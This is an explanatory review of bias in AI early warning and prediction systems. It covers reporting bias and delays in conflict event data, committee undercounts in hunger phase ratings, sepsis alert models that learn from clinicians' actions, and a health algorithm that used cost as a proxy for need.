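# Bias in AI early warning and threat prediction systems: data, model design, training objectives and crisis decisions

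## How early warning systems work and what bias in them means

An early warning system uses past and present data to warn of a harmful event that has not yet happened or is just beginning. Governments, international organisations, aid agencies and armed forces run such systems to anticipate wars, massacres, hunger and missile attacks. A growing number use artificial intelligence (AI). AI here mostly means machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Bias, in its basic sense, is error that tends to go in one direction or affects some places or groups more than others, so it does not average out over many cases.

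Work on conflict early warning surged in the 1970s and early 1980s and again after the genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia, according to *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (Sweijs and Teer, 2022), a Dutch research institute's survey of eleven systems. Money and attention moved to counter-terrorism after 2001, and the Arab uprisings of the early 2010s caught many governments unprepared. The survey defines an early warning as a timely message to people who can still prevent the crisis, soften it or prepare for it, so a model whose output nobody receives is not yet a warning system.

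Conflict forecasts estimate the risk of political violence. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS) forecasts one to thirty-six months ahead, and the European Union's system forecasts up to four years ahead. Hunger classification systems sort areas into phases of food insecurity, from minimal to famine, and project which phase comes next. Missile warning systems use satellites and radars to detect possible launches, and officers have only minutes to judge whether a launch is real.

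The newest early warning tools are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write in ordinary language. They mainly help analysts. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a European Commission workshop, describes language models that track hate speech and incitement in the media and others that re-sort event records for the study of conflict between states. Most of the policymakers surveyed for the workshop regularly used quantitative data, but few had adopted AI tools. Military use is further along, and *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) reports that tools that analyse intelligence and offer commanders ranked courses of action are already in operation in the United States.

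### One warning, from event to decision

Suppose gunmen attack a village in a remote district and kill thirty people. The attack enters a conflict database only if word gets out. A survivor might phone a radio station, a newspaper might pick up the story, and a coder might then enter the date, the place and the number of dead. Events of the same kind have unequal chances of being recorded, and researchers call this reporting bias.

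The label is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. No database has a column for "escalation", so developers define it from the data they have, for example as "at least 25 recorded deaths in the district next month". The thirty deaths count as an escalation under that rule. If the newspaper had printed "about twenty", the same attack would not have counted. A proxy label is a label that stands in for the outcome of interest when nobody recorded that outcome directly.

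The training data are thousands of such cases, each pairing a label with facts available beforehand. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels as closely as its form allows. *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace* (Bressan, 2024) describes the inputs to the EU's Global Conflict Risk Index: levels of democracy and repression, income inequality, infant mortality, corruption, and past conflict in the country and its neighbors. Recent violence tends to be the strongest predictor.

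An early warning system produces a risk score, often a probability, which is a weaker claim than a prediction that war will come. The system issues an alert when the score exceeds a set threshold. In the process that Sweijs and Teer recommend, an analyst then writes a short brief in a fixed format, and someone with credibility takes it to the decision-makers, who debate whether to act, ideally with a list of possible interventions in front of them. Frontline responders and local partners carry out any plan that is agreed.

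The EU's early warning system uses an index that ranks countries once a year but triggers no automatic alarm. Countries already at war, such as Yemen, take the top places. Intelligence staff and regional experts add what the index cannot cover, such as a newly formed military alliance. Senior managers then receive a list of twenty cases and pick ten as priorities for prevention. By Bressan's account, they also weigh the EU's political interests and leverage, so they may drop a high-scoring country for reasons unrelated to its risk. Comparing the final ten with the wars that followed therefore tests the model, the intelligence and the political choices together, which makes bias in any one of them hard to measure. As Bressan notes, outsiders can hardly assess the quality of the intelligence.

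### Systematic error and random error

Suppose two monitors each count the dead in a hundred attacks. Anna is often off by five or ten, but her errors are random, too high about as often as too low, so her total is nearly right. Boris misses one victim in three every time, which is bias. More data would make his estimate more precise but no more accurate, and his total would still be a third too low after a thousand attacks.

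*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction. Bias distorts results systematically, while random error can distort any one result but balances out on average.

The distinction resolves much of an argument at the Commission's workshop. Participants accepted that news is not perfect ground truth, but Schvitz and colleagues record a challenge to the idea that flawed data must produce a flawed model, on the grounds that machine learning can average over many diverse sources. Averaging works for errors that the sources make independently, but if every outlet lacks a correspondent in the same districts, the combined data will have the same gap in coverage.

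Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh, which may be statistically unbiased as a model of Pittsburgh driving but seriously biased as a model of American driving. Similarly, a conflict model may give an unbiased forecast of how many deaths newspapers will report but a badly biased forecast of how many people will die. Anyone who calls a warning system biased or unbiased should therefore say which standard they mean.

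Some statistical bias is deliberate and sensible. Danks and London mention estimators that accept a small bias in exchange for much steadier results on small samples. Wars are rare, so data on them form a small sample.

### Unjustified differences between groups

The second sense of bias comes from public debate about discrimination. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found no agreed definition among experts or states, but found that states which raise the issue share a worry about unfairness. They propose that the term cover skewed performance that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours" depending on social characteristics such as race, gender and class. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, describe bias in similar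 terms, as a systemic and unfair inclination for or against people.

The word "unjustifiably" matters because a system can have a good reason to treat two regions differently, such as when it raises more alerts for the one with more violence. No statistic can determine which reasons are good, so people have to argue for them, and they will disagree.

Bruun and Bo distinguish two ways bias can lead to harm. An AI system may mistake harmless people for a threat, or it may fail to notice civilians at all. A system might make the first error if it treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where many migrant workers use them. Bruun and Bo note that when a system only advises, its flawed advice causes harm only if someone acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun give a humanitarian example, in which a model that draws on social media or mobile phone use may rate people without phones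 as less in need of help. These examples are plausible illustrations, not measured cases. Blanchard and Bruun, whose paper is based on literature and interviews, describe the consequences of bias in the military domain as relatively underexplored.

Statistical bias and unfairness between groups can each occur without the other. A model that overstates the risk of every district by the same five percentage points is statistically biased, but it treats no group worse than another. The EU's modellers made a similar choice. Bressan reports that they preferred false alarms to a tendency to underestimate the risk of conflict. They could have done this by lowering the threshold for a warning, which leaves the estimated probabilities unchanged, or by inflating the scores, which deliberately introduces statistical bias. Neither method is unfair to anyone on its face.

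In the reverse case, a model may be accurate and free of statistical bias but still place people under suspicion for who they are. This could happen if the ethnic make-up of a district really does help to predict violence and the model uses it. Danks and London describe this as a forced choice, because using information that the law forbids breaches a legal standard, while leaving it out can make the forecast deviate from the statistical standard. The two senses of bias are also connected, since Stinson (2022) argues in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias* that statistical bias can itself result in morally important bias. Boris's undercount, for example, would be morally important if the victims he misses mostly belonged to one minority.

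### Where the bias comes from

Blanchard and Bruun name three sources: society, data processing and algorithm development, and use.

Societal bias comes first because it affects every later stage, including decisions about which systems to build and whom to use them on. It enters mostly through the training data. Some populations or environments barely appear in the data, while others appear so often that they become the model's norm, as when Western church architecture represents protected buildings everywhere. Accurate data can be biased too. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a record that correctly shows where armed forces have targeted terrorist cells. If those forces watched some areas much more closely than others, the record is misleading about where terrorism occurs.

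During data processing and algorithm development, developers choose how to label and clean the data, which algorithm to use, what objective to train for and how to measure success. These choices also include proxies, such as the familiar use of a postcode to stand for income or the far more dangerous use of a man's age to stand for combatant status.

Bias in use arises after deployment. A threat-detection tool trained on rural data may be inaccurate in a city. A system that learns from its users' feedback may take on their preferences, and users may trust the output too much because a machine produced it (automation bias). Users may also misread the output. Danks and London give the example of a "surveillance value" attached to a person, which might mean uncertainty about who the person is, the probability that he is doing something suspicious now, or his resemblance to past offenders. A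 country's risk score can be misread in the same way.

The categories overlap, and a single fault can belong to more than one. Few attacks in a remote district reach the news because the roads are bad and no newspaper pays for a correspondent there, so part of the fault comes from society. Another part comes from development, because someone chose to treat the news as a true record of attacks. The classification can also depend on intentions. If the Pittsburgh car is used across America, the fault lies in the training data if its makers meant it for the whole country, and in the use if they meant it only for Pittsburgh.

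### Base rate, precision, recall and calibration

Tracking 100 districts for 100 months gives 10,000 district-months. If violence escalates in 100 of them, the base rate, or the share of cases in which the event occurs, is 1%.

If a model raises an alert before 80 of the 100 escalations, its recall (the share of events preceded by an alert) is 80%. If it also raises an alert in 5% of the 9,900 district-months without an escalation, it produces 495 false alarms.

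| | Escalation | No escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alert | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are followed by the event, which here is 80 out of 575, or about 14%. The model is still rather useful, even though six in seven alerts are false alarms, because a district-month with an alert is about 65 times as likely to see an escalation as one without. Overall accuracy does not reflect this, because the model is right in just under 95% of cases, while a system that never issued an alert would be right in 99%.

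Precision is low mostly because escalation is rare. If violence escalated in 1,000 of the 10,000 district-months, a model with the same recall and the same 5% false alarm rate would produce 800 correct alerts and 450 false ones, raising precision to 64%.

A large number of false alarms is not in itself a sign of bias. Detecting bias requires checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model gave those 575 alerts an average probability of 14%, it was right on average, because about six in seven events with a 14% risk should not happen. If it gave them 50%, the table would be the same, but the model would have heavily and consistently overstated the danger, which is bias.

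The table can also hide a difference between groups. If the districts are divided into a north and a south, with 5,000 district-months and 50 escalations each, the model might catch 48 of the northern escalations and 32 of the southern ones. The total is still 80, but recall is 96% in the north and 64% in the south, and people in the south are nine times as likely to face an escalation without a warning. A gap of 42 to 38 would be much harder to interpret, because with only 50 escalations in each region it could easily be due to chance.

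Unequal precision is weaker evidence of bias, because it can arise even when a model makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate in every region. Suppose the north has 90 of the escalations and the south has 10, while recall and the false alarm rate are the same in both. About 23% of northern alerts are then correct, compared with 3% of southern ones. Whether people in the south have reason to complain depends on whether an alert brings them food aid or soldiers.

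All these figures also depend on the record of attacks being accurate. If some of the 495 "false" alarms came before attacks that nobody reported, the table counts correct warnings as errors.

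## Which events enter the record

Nearly all models that forecast conflict learn from conflict event datasets, which are lists of past attacks compiled mostly from the news. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts deaths from fighting in Africa and the Middle East, points out that these lists supply both the models' most important inputs and the outcomes they predict. An attack that nobody reported is therefore missing from both.

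### From an attack to a row of data

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) covers the world from 1989 and counts only events in which a government or an organised group kills at least one person. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) describes two passes of data collection. Each month coders search a news archive for words such as "dead", "wounded" and "massacre", relying most on Reuters, Agence France-Presse, the Associated Press, the Chinese agency Xinhua and the BBC's translations of local news. In the second pass they turn to other languages, local organisations and social media, mainly to clarify events already recorded and to check conflicts just short of the 25 deaths a year that UCDP requires. This extra work does less for conflicts that the news agencies missed, so wars that get little English-language coverage are at a disadvantage, as they are with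 language models.

ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project, has a broader scope. It also records protests and riots, whether or not anyone dies. Its researchers read sources in more than 75 languages and publish new data every week. They use news media, reports by aid and human rights groups, local monitoring partners, and selected accounts on services such as Telegram. The World Bank's *Conflict Location and Trends Monitor* explains that several sources often report the same event with different details, so a coder has to recognise that they describe one event to avoid recording it twice.

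GDELT, a third widely used dataset, relies mainly on software to extract events from the news. Software can process far more articles than people can, but it can also count one massacre twice when two reports describe it. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* that researchers still check machine-coded data largely against human-coded data. These checks may therefore count a real attack as an error if only the software found it.

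Many attacks never reach the sources that coders use, and remoteness is only one reason. Governments may also hide civilian deaths. *Strategic Reporting*, by Gibilisco and Steinberg, formally models their choice between hiding deaths and admitting to them when human rights groups might investigate. Which events are recorded also depends on the kind of observer. Razakason and colleagues cite a comparison of sources on state terror in Guatemala, in which newspapers favoured the cities, human rights groups emphasised killings with many victims, and eyewitness interviews mostly revealed rural violence.

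Datasets leave out other events deliberately. In *Measurement Sophistry*, a reply to critics of UCDP, Öberg (2025) stresses that UCDP measures three defined types of lethal violence rather than political violence in general. These are fighting that involves a state, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians.

Events that enter the record can be given the wrong location. When a report names only a province, UCDP assigns the event to a single point, typically the province's centre, and adds a code for the low precision. If developers ignore the code, they will train their model on a hotspot that does not exist. Coders also have to turn vague words into numbers. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) reports that UCDP enters "many" dead as 3 and "dozens" as 24. If a model defines escalation as at least 25 deaths, an attack reported to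 have killed "dozens" will fall one death below the threshold.

### The chance of a report

The simplest model of reporting bias is a multiplication:

recorded events = true events × chance that an event is reported

Suppose two districts each suffer 100 attacks in a year. District A has a newspaper and good phone coverage, so 80% of its attacks enter the record. District B has neither, so only 20% of its attacks do.

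| | True events | Chance of a report | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| District B | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| District B, after violence doubles | 200 | 0.2 | 40 |
| District B, after reporting doubles | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |

Districts A and B are equally violent, but A appears four times as violent as B. When violence doubles in B, it has twice as many attacks as A but still appears half as violent. The last row shows the same 40 recorded events, although violence has not changed. Reporting may have increased because a phone company put up a mast or an earlier alert brought monitors to the district. Nobody could tell from the record alone whether violence or reporting had increased.

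The record still shows the correct trend within a district as long as the chance of a report stays constant, so the rise from 20 to 40 reflects a real doubling. But comparisons between districts are wrong, and any fixed threshold corresponds to a different number of attacks in each. If an agency reacts at 50 recorded events a year, District A reaches that point after about 63 attacks and District B after 250.

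Testing the model on the same record will not expose the problem. Suppose a model forecasts 80 events in A and 20 in B for the following year, and conditions stay the same. The new record again has about 80 and 20, so the model looks almost perfect. A second model that forecast the true figures, 100 in each district, would appear to be wrong by 20 in A and 80 in B, and its developers would probably discard it.

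Any input that correlates with better reporting, such as phone coverage or closeness to the capital, can improve the test score because it helps predict which events will reach the news. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *When Early Warning Is Built on Uncertain Data*, a trainee who built warning maps for South Sudan described the danger as predicting "visibility rather than vulnerability". The essay gives no figures, but researchers have measured the effect in Afghanistan.

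### Comparisons with independent records

To measure how likely an event is to appear in the news, researchers need a second record that does not depend on news reports. US and coalition forces kept such a record of incidents during the war in Afghanistan.

Weidmann (2015), in *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, compared the military log with events that UCDP had coded from international news. He matched 1,077 deadly clashes between the Taliban and coalition forces in 2008 and 2009, as he explained on Good Authority, a political science website. The news-based data placed only about half of them within 15 km of the location in the log, and the errors grew with distance from densely populated areas. The two sources agreed on the number of dead in about half of the cases. Where they differed, the media did not consistently report too many deaths or too few.

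These results are fairly reassuring for forecasts on a coarse map. Mittermaier and colleagues use grid cells about 55 km across and consider errors of this size acceptable. But both sources recorded all 1,077 clashes, so they can't be used to estimate how many attacks the media missed. Vesco and colleagues cite Weidmann's later finding that international news reported only 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents started in Afghanistan in 2008.

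Whether an attack enters news-based data depends partly on phone coverage. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) found that international media were more likely to report attacks in areas with phone coverage. In the news-based data, phone coverage appeared to increase violence, but this effect disappeared when Weidmann used a military log that contained almost all insurgent attacks. A forecasting model trained on the news data would have learned to associate phone coverage with violence, and testing it on more news data would not have revealed the error.

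Researchers dispute whether the same is true in Africa. Weidmann reasoned that the media will report an attack that kills twenty people whether or not the area has phone coverage. If reporting bias explains the link between phones and violence, the link should weaken among deadlier attacks, and in African data it did. Hollenbach and Pierskalla, who had first reported the link, found in their own tests that it held steady as the number of deaths rose. According to Razakason and colleagues, Hollenbach and Pierskalla also added invented attacks to areas without phone coverage, and the link remained even when they assumed that a quarter of the attacks there were missing.

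A quarter is a modest assumption compared with the Afghan figures. But the dispute depends on how much the loss differs between covered and uncovered areas, and that difference could be much smaller than the total loss. Both sides also had to use media-based data, so neither could check its answer against a record like the military log in Afghanistan.

Elsewhere, the share of killings missing from the record varies widely. Vesco and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 30% of killings of trade unionists in Colombia between 1999 and 2008 went unreported. ACLED calls its death count for Sudan a conservative minimum. A survey-based study put violent deaths in Khartoum state alone at more than 26,000 in the first 14 months of the war, which is more than ACLED recorded in the entire country. ACLED says its figures are lower mainly because it excludes deaths from hunger and lack of health care,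 but that cannot explain this gap, because the 26,000 deaths were violent. Some probably never reached ACLED's sources, and others may have appeared only in totals that its researchers could not tie to a specific incident.

Even when an attack reaches the news, the recorded death toll may be too low. Vesco and colleagues surveyed 13 UCDP coders to estimate by how much. For a recorded toll of 13, for example, each coder rated how likely it was that the true number was 0, 1 to 3, 4 to 12, exactly 13, and so on. The researchers fitted probability curves to the answers and estimated that, on average, a recorded toll of 1 meant slightly more than 2 deaths, and a toll of 100 meant about 130. The coders thought recorded figures tended to be too high only above roughly 23,000.

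The coders have good reason to expect an undercount, since they often know of deaths they cannot document well enough to include. But this expectation is not a measurement, and it fits poorly with the Afghan comparison, where the errors went in both directions.

### Late reports

Some attacks enter the record too late to help with a forecast. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each new African event first appeared. They needed weekly copies because ACLED replaces an event's timestamp whenever it edits the event. More than half of the events appeared within two weeks, but many took much longer. For the week of 17 June 2024, the 30 June copy contained 445 events, and a copy from December contained 870.

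The researchers then estimated the weekly rate at which still-missing events entered the record, adjusting for event type and country conditions. They estimated that the rate was about 19% higher in democracies, and about 19% lower in autocracies that hold elections, than in closed autocracies. Deadlier events tended to appear sooner. Protests appeared quickly, perhaps because organisers often seek publicity, while battles and attacks on civilians took longer.

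Patterns of delay also varied by country. In Sudan, most reports came in the first five weeks, and distance from the capital made almost no difference. In Cameroon, an event still missing from the record was most likely to appear around the thirteenth week, and reporting was slowest roughly 250 km from the capital.

Razakason and colleagues found that events appeared sooner where journalists censored themselves more. They suggest that self-censorship may keep some stories out of the news entirely instead of delaying them. A country with short reporting delays could therefore still have a very incomplete record.

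A forecaster working on 30 June would have had only about half of the events from the week of 17 June. Steady violence would therefore have looked like a sharp fall, and if attacks had doubled that week from 435 to 870, the first count of 445 would have looked like almost no change. Because models rely heavily on recent violence, this error carries over into their forecasts. It can also make a country with slow reporting look calmer than a neighbour with fast reporting.

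Developers will miss this error in tests on past data if they use today's archive, which already includes the late reports. They need the data as it stood on the day of each forecast. Mittermaier and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by ending their data three months before the first month of each forecast, to match what would have been available in practice. The gap gives late reports some time to arrive, but the forecasts cannot reflect violence that broke out in those three months.

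Very old events can enter the record all at once. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events in South Sudan from a single source, all more than 40 weeks old. Its data for all of 2023 had less than half as many events there (1,738). Razakason and colleagues excluded such batches from their analysis, but a model retrained after one would be trained on a very different record of the country's past.

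### Repairs and what they assume

The most direct way to fill gaps in the record is to combine several sources. If two sources each catch 20% of the attacks in District B, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 36%. If both depend on the same phone network, the second source may add almost nothing. Coders also need to recognise duplicates, or the total will be too high. A new source that covers only one country or starts only this year can create an apparent rise in violence, so developers should add its older reports or allow for the change.

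Researchers can also use overlapping sources to estimate how many events every source missed. Suppose newspapers report 40 attacks, witnesses describe 30 in interviews, and 12 appear in both lists. The newspapers reported 12 of the 30 attacks that witnesses described, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all attacks, the true total is 100. The two lists together contain 58 different attacks, so 42 would be missing from both.

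This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change an attack's chance of being on the other. If the newspapers and the interviewers both stayed near towns, they might have 24 attacks in common, and the estimate would drop to 50. If the newspapers covered the cities while the interviewers worked in villages, much as in Guatemala, they might have only 6 in common, and the estimate would rise to 200. Failing to match two descriptions of the same attack also raises the estimate. With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some of the connections between them, but the estimate still leaves out attacks that could not have appeared on any list. Compiling such lists is slow and mostly happens after a war has ended, so the method is better suited to correcting training data than to correcting this month's figures.

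Researchers can correct for late reports by nowcasting, which means estimating the present from incomplete data. Epidemiologists used it widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. If 51% of events normally appear by the first count, a count of 445 implies about 870 events in total. The correction depends on reports arriving at the usual speed. If an internet shutdown meant that only 25% of 870 events appeared in time, the first count would be about 218, and the correction would raise it to only about 425. If a crisis drew so many journalists that 80% appeared in time, the corrected figure would be about 1,360. Razakason and colleagues did not build a nowcasting system for ACLED, but their results suggest that one would need to allow for delays that differ by country. Nowcasting also cannot recover events that never enter the record.

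A more ambitious approach is to model the errors in the record directly. This is difficult because the number of recorded events depends on both the number of attacks and the chance that each is reported. Twenty recorded events could mean 100 attacks with a 20% chance of a report or 25 attacks with an 80% chance. Separating violence from reporting requires outside information, such as a military log, or a factor that affects reporting but not violence. Phone coverage would not qualify if phones also help armed groups to organise. Weidmann's comparison of small and large attacks avoids this problem by assuming that the media report large attacks everywhere. In a war with communications blackouts, the media may miss large attacks too, and the comparison could then fail to detect a serious bias.

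Other models deal with entries for events that never happened. Razakason and colleagues describe one by Fritz and colleagues, who treated data on the Syrian civil war as a mixture of real events and noise. Their model estimates the probability that each event is real from patterns such as rivalry between groups. This depends on real violence following those patterns. The model might give a low probability to a real first attack in a peaceful area, which is the kind of event an early warning system needs to detect.

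Forecasters can use the coder survey by Vesco and colleagues to correct death tolls, replacing the single number for each event with a range of plausible tolls. In the 2024 version, the range depends on the recorded toll and the type of violence, but not on the quality of information from the country. The version published in a journal in 2026 comes with software for use on future UCDP releases.

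The UCDP coders regarded Syria as a well-covered war in 2020–2022 and Ethiopia as a poorly covered one. Yet the correction raised Syria's death toll by almost 60% and left Ethiopia's average estimate close to the recorded figure, though with a very wide range. Syria's record consists mostly of small events, which receive the largest proportional corrections, while a single entry accounts for 75,340 of the deaths in Ethiopia. The correction can only adjust events already in the data, so it adds nothing for any small attacks in Ethiopia that went unreported.

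## What the label stands for

A conflict database can record an attack promptly, with the right date, place and death toll, and still mislead a model. Suppose a militia kills thirty farmers and the army describes the dead as rebels. A coder who has only the army's statement records the event as a battle. A model trained on this data to forecast attacks on civilians will then treat the event as a case where no such attack took place.

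Training fits a model to its label, whatever the developers call that label. Let Y be the outcome that matters, L the label and X the facts known beforehand. With enough data and a flexible enough form, the model's forecast approaches the average of L for each X, so its bias as a forecast of Y is:

bias = average of L given X − average of Y given X

Adding cases to a database does not correct systematic labeling errors. If coders record 30 of every 100 attacks on civilians as battles, a model trained on those labels will forecast about 70 attacks for every 100 that occur.

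Measuring this gap requires a second, better record of Y. No such record exists for nuclear missile attacks, because no such attack has ever happened. The best measurements come from hunger monitoring and medicine.

### Hunger phases set by committee

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is the standard international system for rating acute hunger, and its ratings guide about six billion dollars of aid a year. The ratings are an obvious label for a model that forecasts food crises. But surveys can't measure food insecurity directly, so they ask households what they eat, how varied their diet is, how often they go hungry and how they cope, for example by skipping meals. Answers to these different questions often point to different phases for the same place at the same time.

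In each country, a committee of analysts from UN agencies, aid groups and national institutions decides the label. It meets behind closed doors two to four times a year and weighs the surveys together with food prices, conflict and natural disasters. For each area, the analysts agree on the share of people in each of five phases. If at least 20% of people are in phase 3 ("crisis") or worse, the whole area counts as being in crisis, which donors take to mean that it needs urgent help. An area with 15% of people in those phases counts only as "stressed".

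Lentz and colleagues (2025) examined these decisions in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*. They interviewed 21 people who knew the system well and heard a common suspicion that committees inflate the figures to attract money, but the data suggested that the figures were too low.

The researchers started with 9,394 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. Most committees round to the nearest five percentage points, so the researchers counted the areas at each step and fitted a smooth curve to estimate the counts if the 20% line had no influence. Committees had put 46% more areas at 15% than the curve predicted, 15% fewer at 25%, and 19% fewer at 30%. They had apparently placed some areas just below the line that belonged above it.

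In their discussion, the researchers go too far when they conclude that 46% of the areas rated below crisis should probably be rated in crisis. If the curve predicts 100 areas at the 15% step and committees put 146 there, the surplus is 46 out of 146, or just under a third. That calculation doesn't cover areas at other steps below 20%.

For 1,849 of the assessments, from 15 countries, Lentz and colleagues also had the survey results that the committees had used. By a simple average of the indicators, 293.1 million people were in phase 3 or worse. The committees counted 226.9 million, more than a fifth fewer. Both totals count people again each time a committee reassessed their area. Undercounts outnumbered overcounts in 14 of the 15 countries. By a rough calculation, only about 6.5% of the shortfall arose near the 20% line, so moving the line would not remove most of it.

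The shortfall grew where the indicators disagreed more, which suggests that committees respond to uncertainty by choosing lower numbers. Members may fear being accused of raising false alarms. They may also lower their figures because they expect food aid to arrive, but the researchers could test this only in Afghanistan, and the result was inconclusive.

The average of the indicators is also a proxy, since the study did not observe hunger directly. The IPC trains its committees not to rely on a simple average, because the same answer can mean different things. Eating wild foods, for example, is normal for secure households in some places and a sign of distress in others. The result held when the researchers left out any single indicator, but that check would not reveal a fault common to all of them. The evidence that committees tend to underestimate hunger is therefore stronger than the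 evidence for the figure of one in five. The surplus at 15% points to underestimation without relying on the average, provided that hunger has no natural jump at 20%.

Lentz and colleagues did not test a machine learning model, but one trained on IPC phases would presumably learn the committees' caution along with the pattern of hunger, and would score higher for it when tested against next season's phases. Developers could train on the survey indicators instead. They would then at least have to state how they combine conflicting indicators. That would not help where there are no surveys. The World Bank notes that 18 of the 65 countries and territories selected for a recent report on food crises had no usable data on acute hunger.

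### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis warning model from Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital bills and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians noticed, at the time they noticed it. The model also used antibiotic orders as inputs.

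Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 9:00 and orders antibiotics at 9:10. The order raises the patient's score enough to trigger an alert at 9:20, and at 10:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The model is credited with 40 minutes' warning, but the doctor had already suspected the infection for 20 minutes when the alert came.

Evaluations of such models mostly use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83. Michigan researchers found 0.63 when they checked the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, using a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health authorities use.

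*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) then measured how much of the model's performance came from scores produced after doctors had acted. The study used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and removed the later scores in two steps. It counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis) as signs of treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria.

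| Scores included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, precision is about the same as the base rate, so choosing patients at random would have worked about as well. Some of the fall in performance occurs because hospitals know less about a patient early in the stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no orders from clinicians, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further over the same step, from 0.62 to 0.47, so its dependence on clinicians' behaviour probably accounts for part of the drop and the more limited data for the rest.

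A spokesperson defended Epic by telling Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals had published evidence of better patient outcomes. One such study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider that study open to serious bias. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking for sepsis may diagnose more mild cases. The death rate among labelled patients would then fall even if treatment had not improved.

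Epic's second model, released in 2022, uses the international Sepsis-3 definition as its label, has a more flexible form, and can be trained on each hospital's own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. The old model did worse on the same patients at every site. The new model's precision was still modest, at 13% to 26% with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

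Dutta and colleagues tested the second model at hospitals in the northeastern United States and mostly agreed. Under Sepsis-3, discarding scores produced after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference. But discarding those produced after the first lactate test cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, which fits poorly with their conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly.

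Epic changed the label, the form of the model and the training data at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the label. The new label still depends on doctors, because under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model warned of a case that every doctor missed, the evaluation would count the warning as a false alarm.

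Conflict data are safer in one respect, because databases date an attack to the day it happened rather than the day a government reacted. The danger returns if developers define a crisis by an official act, such as a state of emergency or a Security Council meeting, or if the inputs include embassy evacuations and peacekeeper deployments. A model could then appear to warn a week ahead when its forecasts only reflected what officials already believed. No one seems to have measured this in a working conflict system. An evaluator could easily adapt Kamran and colleagues' method by discarding every forecast issued after the first official response and measuring the accuracy of the rest.

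### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

The clearest measured example of a proxy label comes from a large US hospital that used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for a programme offering extra help. The algorithm predicted how much each person's care would cost in the coming year. Cost seemed a sensible proxy for need because sick people usually cost more and insurers record costs carefully.

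In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with the patients' health. They had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs, so they could check how well cost, the label, reflected health. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

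The algorithm's scores were a much worse measure of illness than of cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had poorer access to care. Their scores were lower as a result. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm would have passed an audit that compared predicted with actual costs.

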